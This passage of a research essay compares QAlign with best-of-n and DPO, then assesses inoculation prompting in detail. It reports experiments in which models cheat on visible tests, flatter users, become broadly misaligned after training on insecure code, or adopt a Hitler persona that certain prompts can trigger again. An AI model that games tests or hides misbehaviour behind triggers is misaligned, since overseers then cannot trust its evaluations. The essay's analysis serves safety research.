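| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
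| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign beats best-of-n by 13.6 points, but a plain majority vote, which uses no reward model, already beats best-of-n by 8.8 points. QAlign beats the DPO model on average because of MATH500 and TruthfulQA, and narrowly loses on the other three benchmarks. The weighted vote targets the same distribution as QAlign but approximates it by reweighting independent responses. The 7.9-point gap between the two methods supports Korbak's advice to treat the target and the method of approximating it as separate problems.

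Faria and Smith write that fine-tuning on preferences can be cast as Bayesian inference, and they name the prior, the evidence and the posterior. For this they cite Korbak's distribution-matching paper instead of the Bayesian one, probably because the two have the same first author and year. The sampler came from earlier work by Faria and co-authors on machine translation, and the formula would have been enough to apply it here without the Bayesian reading. The Bayesian reading arguably contributes more to the final vote, which treats the samples as beliefs about the right answer.

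They set β to the value at which the algorithm accepted about half of its proposals, which was 1 for one reward model and 0.5 for another, instead of following the reading. Because β determines the target distribution, they in effect chose what to sample based on the sampler's efficiency. They also used QAlign to replace training, not to check a target beforehand, so Korbak's proposal has still not been properly tested.

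### Wording the claims

The DPO paper's subtitle tells readers that their language model is "secretly" a reward model, and Korbak's post describes the penalized objective as "secretly" variational inference. Both phrases are memorable and correct about the mathematics, but they don't indicate whether the result concerns an ideal optimum or a trained model. More careful wording would differ for each kind of claim:

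| Claim | Easy to misread | Clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "The penalty comes from Bayes' rule." | "Earlier teams used the penalty for other reasons. We show that it also follows from Bayes' rule." |
| Equivalence | "RLHF is Bayesian inference." | "The optimum of the penalized objective is a Bayesian posterior. We did not measure how close trained models come to it." |
| Explanatory | "The penalty works because it preserves the prior." | "We suspect that the penalty works by preserving the prior. If so, removing it should reduce variety at equal reward." |
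| Guarantee | "Best-of-n is a safe form of optimization." | "Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely. If 5% of responses to a prompt are harmful, up to 56% of its choices could be." |

Lipton and Steinhardt recommend separating speculation from results. They praise the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its comparison with sexual reproduction in a section called "Motivation", so that readers don't mistake it for a finding. An author proposing a new formal interpretation could likewise put the parts that no experiment has tested in a separate section.

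Readers are most likely to mistake an equivalence for a guarantee when the theory uses reassuring terms such as "optimal", "pessimistic" and "posterior". Authors can prevent this by stating the equivalence and one bad outcome it permits in the same sentence. For the KL penalty, that sentence might read: "The optimal model is the exact posterior for the reward it was given, so if the reward model scores false answers too highly, the posterior will also make those answers more likely."

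## A full assessment of one recent method: inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting lets developers train a model on flawed examples while teaching it less of the flaw. Suppose a set of coding solutions could help a model learn Python, but every solution cheats by returning the one answer that the visible test checks. The developers leave the solutions as they are and add a line to each training prompt asking for code that cheats in this way. After training, they drop the line. The model then cheats less than one trained on the same solutions without the added line.

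Two teams published the method in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). Daniel Tan suggested the name to the second team after they discovered that both teams were testing the same idea.

### The main experiments

Wichers and colleagues worked in four settings, mostly with small open models. They also measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and correlated this with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation:

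| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Harassment in replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |

They also trained the Qwen 2 base model entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, probably because it picked up Python syntax and instruction-following from the bad examples. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, were much less effective. The wording mattered a lot. Telling Gemma to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced its sycophancy far more than telling it to "respond" that way.

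Tan and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1. In one experiment, they rewrote the answers to maths problems in capitalized Spanish and inoculated against one of the two traits, Spanish or capitalization. They repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, using an instruction to answer in Spanish as the inoculation prompt. When they later asked that model to be concise, it gave capitalized English 75% of the time, compared with 2% for a model trained without inoculation. Without the request to be concise, the inoculated model did so 35% of the time.

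The more important experiments concern *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated this for three datasets. The models still wrote insecure code when the line was absent, so the inoculation had blocked the spread to other topics but not the narrow habit.

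Both teams used only supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for production models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in that setting by MacDiarmid and co-authors, which found that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with preference training. The researchers altered 5% of the data to teach a Llama model traits such as overconfidence, and inoculation substantially reduced most of these traits.

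### Where the idea came from

The dated documents lead back to a control experiment. Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and co-authors discovered emergent misalignment by training models on insecure code that users hadn't asked for. As a control, they kept the same code but changed the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The team suggested that the assistant's behaviour in the control could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

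Tan and Niels Warncke co-wrote both that paper and the inoculation paper, which uses inoculation to explain the control. Wichers and colleagues cite the control as a demonstration of the method. Two of Wichers's co-authors, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, had also found that *removing* an explanatory context from training prompts increased reward hacking. Neither inoculation paper states where the idea came from, but it most likely came from a surprising control and an informal explanation of it, so the method was probably found neither by pure trial and error nor by derivation.

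The more formal theory came four months after the method. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, February 2026) proposes that training updates a model's beliefs about which character it is playing, and offers this as an explanation of inoculation prompting. The paper credits the general idea to several writers from 2022 onwards. Sam Marks had advised the project by Wichers and colleagues, so he knew the method when he wrote down the theory. Persona selection is therefore a post hoc justification of inoculation prompting, although its central idea is already present in the explanation of the 2025 control.

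### Beliefs about a character

On this account, a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, or *personas*. An AI assistant is one of these characters, and the model starts with its probability spread over several hypotheses about what the assistant is like. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, each training example raises the probability of hypotheses that predict the example and lowers the probability of those that predict the opposite. The result is a posterior distribution over personas.

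Marks and colleagues put this in words and not as a formula, so the calculation here is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.02 to the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant writes bad code with probability 0.9 and a benign one with probability 0.05. After one example of bad code, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | bad code) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

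A second example would raise this to 0.87. Now suppose the prompt asked for bad code, and the benign assistant complies with probability 0.9. The example is then equally likely from either character, and the belief stays at 0.02:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.9) = 0.02

Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

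The calculation depends on at least four assumptions:

1. Training mainly changes the weight on characters the model already knows.
2. It changes the weights roughly as Bayes' rule would.
3. With the prompt, a benign assistant is as likely to misbehave as a malicious one.
4. What the model learns about the assistant under one prompt applies under every other prompt.

The first has some support from work on GPT-4o, cited by Marks and colleagues, that found an internal feature controlling emergent misalignment. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the misalignment seems to draw on something the model learned before fine-tuning.

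Together, the second and third assumptions are much stricter than they look. If the benign assistant complied half as often as the malicious one, ten examples would raise the belief in malice to 95%. With 6,000 independent examples, compliance rates of 0.89 for the benign assistant and 0.90 for the malicious one would make malice nearly certain. Real prompts don't match the two rates nearly this closely. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour before training, possibly because the model refused. If inoculation works anyway, each example must have far less effect in training than Bayes' rule implies, and nobody has worked out how much less. The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty has the same gap, since it doesn't determine the value of β.

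The theory also fits some versions of the method better than others. Marks and colleagues discuss a prompt that asks for insecure code, but the prompt that worked so well for Tan and colleagues calls the assistant evil without asking for anything. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the loss was computed on the prompts as well as the responses. The OpenAI service that Tan and colleagues used computes it on the responses alone. Persona selection gives no obvious reason to prefer either way of computing the loss.

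### Two rival explanations

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the training responses less surprising, so the model has less to learn from them. This follows from how the training works, without assuming any belief about anyone's character. If a model gives the next token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. A prompt that raises the probability of a bad response from 0.05 to 0.9 therefore reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.1.

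Aram Ebtekar, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues, developed a simple formula along similar lines. If we score a trait without the prompt before and after training,

after = before + k × (target − prompted)

Here "target" is the trait's level in the training responses, "prompted" is its level when the untrained model sees the inoculation prompt, and k measures how well a change learned with the prompt carries over to use without it. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for playfulness, the training responses score 80, and the prompt raises the untrained model's score to 70. If k is 1, inoculated training raises the model's score only to 20. If the prompt had raised the untrained model's score to 85, the trained model would score 5, making it less playful than before training.

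The formula is easier to falsify than the persona account. Ebtekar tested it by training GPT-4.1 mini on responses with two chosen traits and scoring eight traits in all. Across 32 measurements, k was consistently close to 1, though it fell somewhat for large effects. The formula also explains why inoculating against playfulness prevented the model from learning empathy, which the team wanted to keep. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so inoculating against one trait also suppressed the other.

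Bhalla and colleagues derive a similar subtraction from the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty. They split the reward into a sum of scores for concepts, and argue that the prompt already supplies the unwanted concept, so training only has to supply the rest. This argument holds if adding the prompt doesn't change the target, as when a model imitates fixed responses. With a KL penalty, whether it holds depends on the reference model. If the reference model also sees the prompt, the optimal model still multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the full e^(r/β), so training still has to supply the unwanted concept.

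The other rival explanation is that the model learns the bad behaviour but ties it to the inoculation prompt. Developers then see good behaviour by default because they have removed that prompt.

In their simplest forms, the three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Belief about the character | Less surprise | Tied to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with an unrelated prompt | No protection | No protection | Protection | Little or no protection |
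| Train with a prompt that calls the assistant malicious | Little protection | Protection | Protection | Strong protection |
| Later use a harmless prompt that resembles the training prompt | No misbehaviour | Little misbehaviour | Misbehaviour returns | It often returns |

For the first row, Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely matched one of their working prompts but left out the remark that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors, and it did not protect the model. They also taught a Qwen model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German responses. Including the prompt "You are Alice" in this training kept the model from speaking German as Bob, but only if it had already learned who Alice was. The effect evidently depends on what the prompt leads the model to expect, which is hard to explain if any distinctive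 prompt can act as a trigger.

The second row is less decisive than it looks, because a defender of persona selection could reasonably reply that calling the assistant evil gives it a part to play, as in the school play. But if a polite request and an accusation of evil both make writing bad code innocent, this test can't distinguish persona selection from the explanation that the prompt makes the code less surprising. A better test would compare two prompts that bring out insecure code equally often before training, one giving a legitimate reason and the other calling the assistant wicked. The two should protect equally well if less surprise is the whole explanation, but the legitimate reason should protect better if the model is drawing conclusions about character.

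The explanation that inoculation prompts work by making the cheating less surprising also has a problem. None of the prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on the Qwen 2 base model made it cheat before training, yet they still worked. The model may have learned to follow the instruction during the first training steps, which would have made later cheating less surprising. Without measurements from those steps, this is a guess.

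### When the behaviour comes back

If the belief stayed at 0.02, an inoculated model should be about as safe as the original under any harmless prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code and inoculated with the line about a malicious, evil assistant. These models gave substantial numbers of misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

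Another of their experiments used 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time in the format used for those answers. Inoculating with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying mostly suppressed the persona in nine of ten training runs and failed in the other. Restoring the instruction brought the rate close to 100%. Telling the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character also often brought the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the persona returned only under very similar wording.

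*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar with an invented token in the training prompts. Mentioning the token after that training raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0.21 to 0.51 on familiar kinds of questions and from 0.17 to 0.37 on unfamiliar ones. Negating the prompt often still triggered the behaviour.

These opposite prompts are hard for persona selection to explain, since an instruction to be truthful ought to favour an honest character. The theory does allow the context to change which persona appears, so it is compatible with the behaviour returning under some prompts. Marks and colleagues also argue that nonsense strings can break a model's safety training because of bugs in how the model portrays the assistant. If the opposite prompts and every other implausible trigger also count as bugs, no trigger could refute the theory.

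*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, prompts brought the behaviour back more often when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours.

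Dubiński and colleagues also ran a test that bears directly on surprise. They had GPT-4.1 answer trivia questions wrongly under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. A model should find little to learn in its own responses, so the team discarded any response containing a word that began with "a" to leave something to learn. For comparison, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from another model, Qwen3-32B. Under the original inoculation prompt, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, while the model trained on Qwen's answers did so 21.6% of the time. Only the model trained on Qwen's answers also misbehaved under harmless or opposite variants of the prompt.

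In two other models, misbehaviour under such prompts increased as the training responses became less probable to the model. The less-surprise explanation predicts this pattern, though training Qwen3-32B on its own responses didn't reliably help. The best current explanation probably combines the two rivals, so that a prompt that already brings out the behaviour reduces how much the model learns, and the model ties much of what it still learns to the prompt. Tan and colleagues had suggested roughly this in 2025.

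### A verdict on each claim

The claim that inoculation prompting came from persona selection is false for the published theory, because the method came first. The claim is partly true for the informal idea that writing bad code is innocent when someone has asked for it, which the team that ran the 2025 control had already proposed.

The equivalence claim is unproven. None of these experiments compares a change in a model with the change that Bayes' rule requires, and the arithmetic for thousands of examples makes close agreement unlikely. Ebtekar's formula is better supported as a description of what the method does, at least for simple traits in one small model.

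The explanatory claim has partial support. The meaning of the prompt matters, as the persona selection explanation implies. But the explanation that the prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising implies this too, and has more quantitative evidence. Neither explains why an instruction to behave well should bring the bad behaviour back.

Inoculation prompting comes with no guarantee. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of six models more likely to follow a direct request for the unwanted behaviour, so developers can't even assume an inoculated model is at least as safe as an ordinary one.

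The explanations do change developers' decisions, some more than others. The less-surprise explanation implies that developers should test candidate prompts on the untrained model and keep the one that brings out the behaviour most strongly, which takes far less compute than a training run for each prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* did this when its first prompts proved too weak, generating ten rephrasings and choosing one that told the model to play a villainous advisor. The persona-selection explanation would favour prompts that make the behaviour acceptable, but nobody has shown that these work better than other prompts that bring out the behaviour equally strongly.

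Evidence that models tie the behaviour to the prompt has led researchers to change the method. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) puts the inoculation prompt only on examples that show the unwanted trait and gives the clean ones neutral or negated prompts. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a new token that they remove before release, so that users can't type it. The token worked against reward hacking but not against sycophancy or harassment, and they conclude that it hides the behaviour without deleting it.

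It should also change how developers test inoculated models. A developer who trusted the calculation in which the belief stays at 0.02 would run the standard questions, see almost no misaligned answers and release the model. Dubiński and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat those questions before release with the inoculation prompt, with harmless prompts that resemble it, and with prompts that ask for the opposite.
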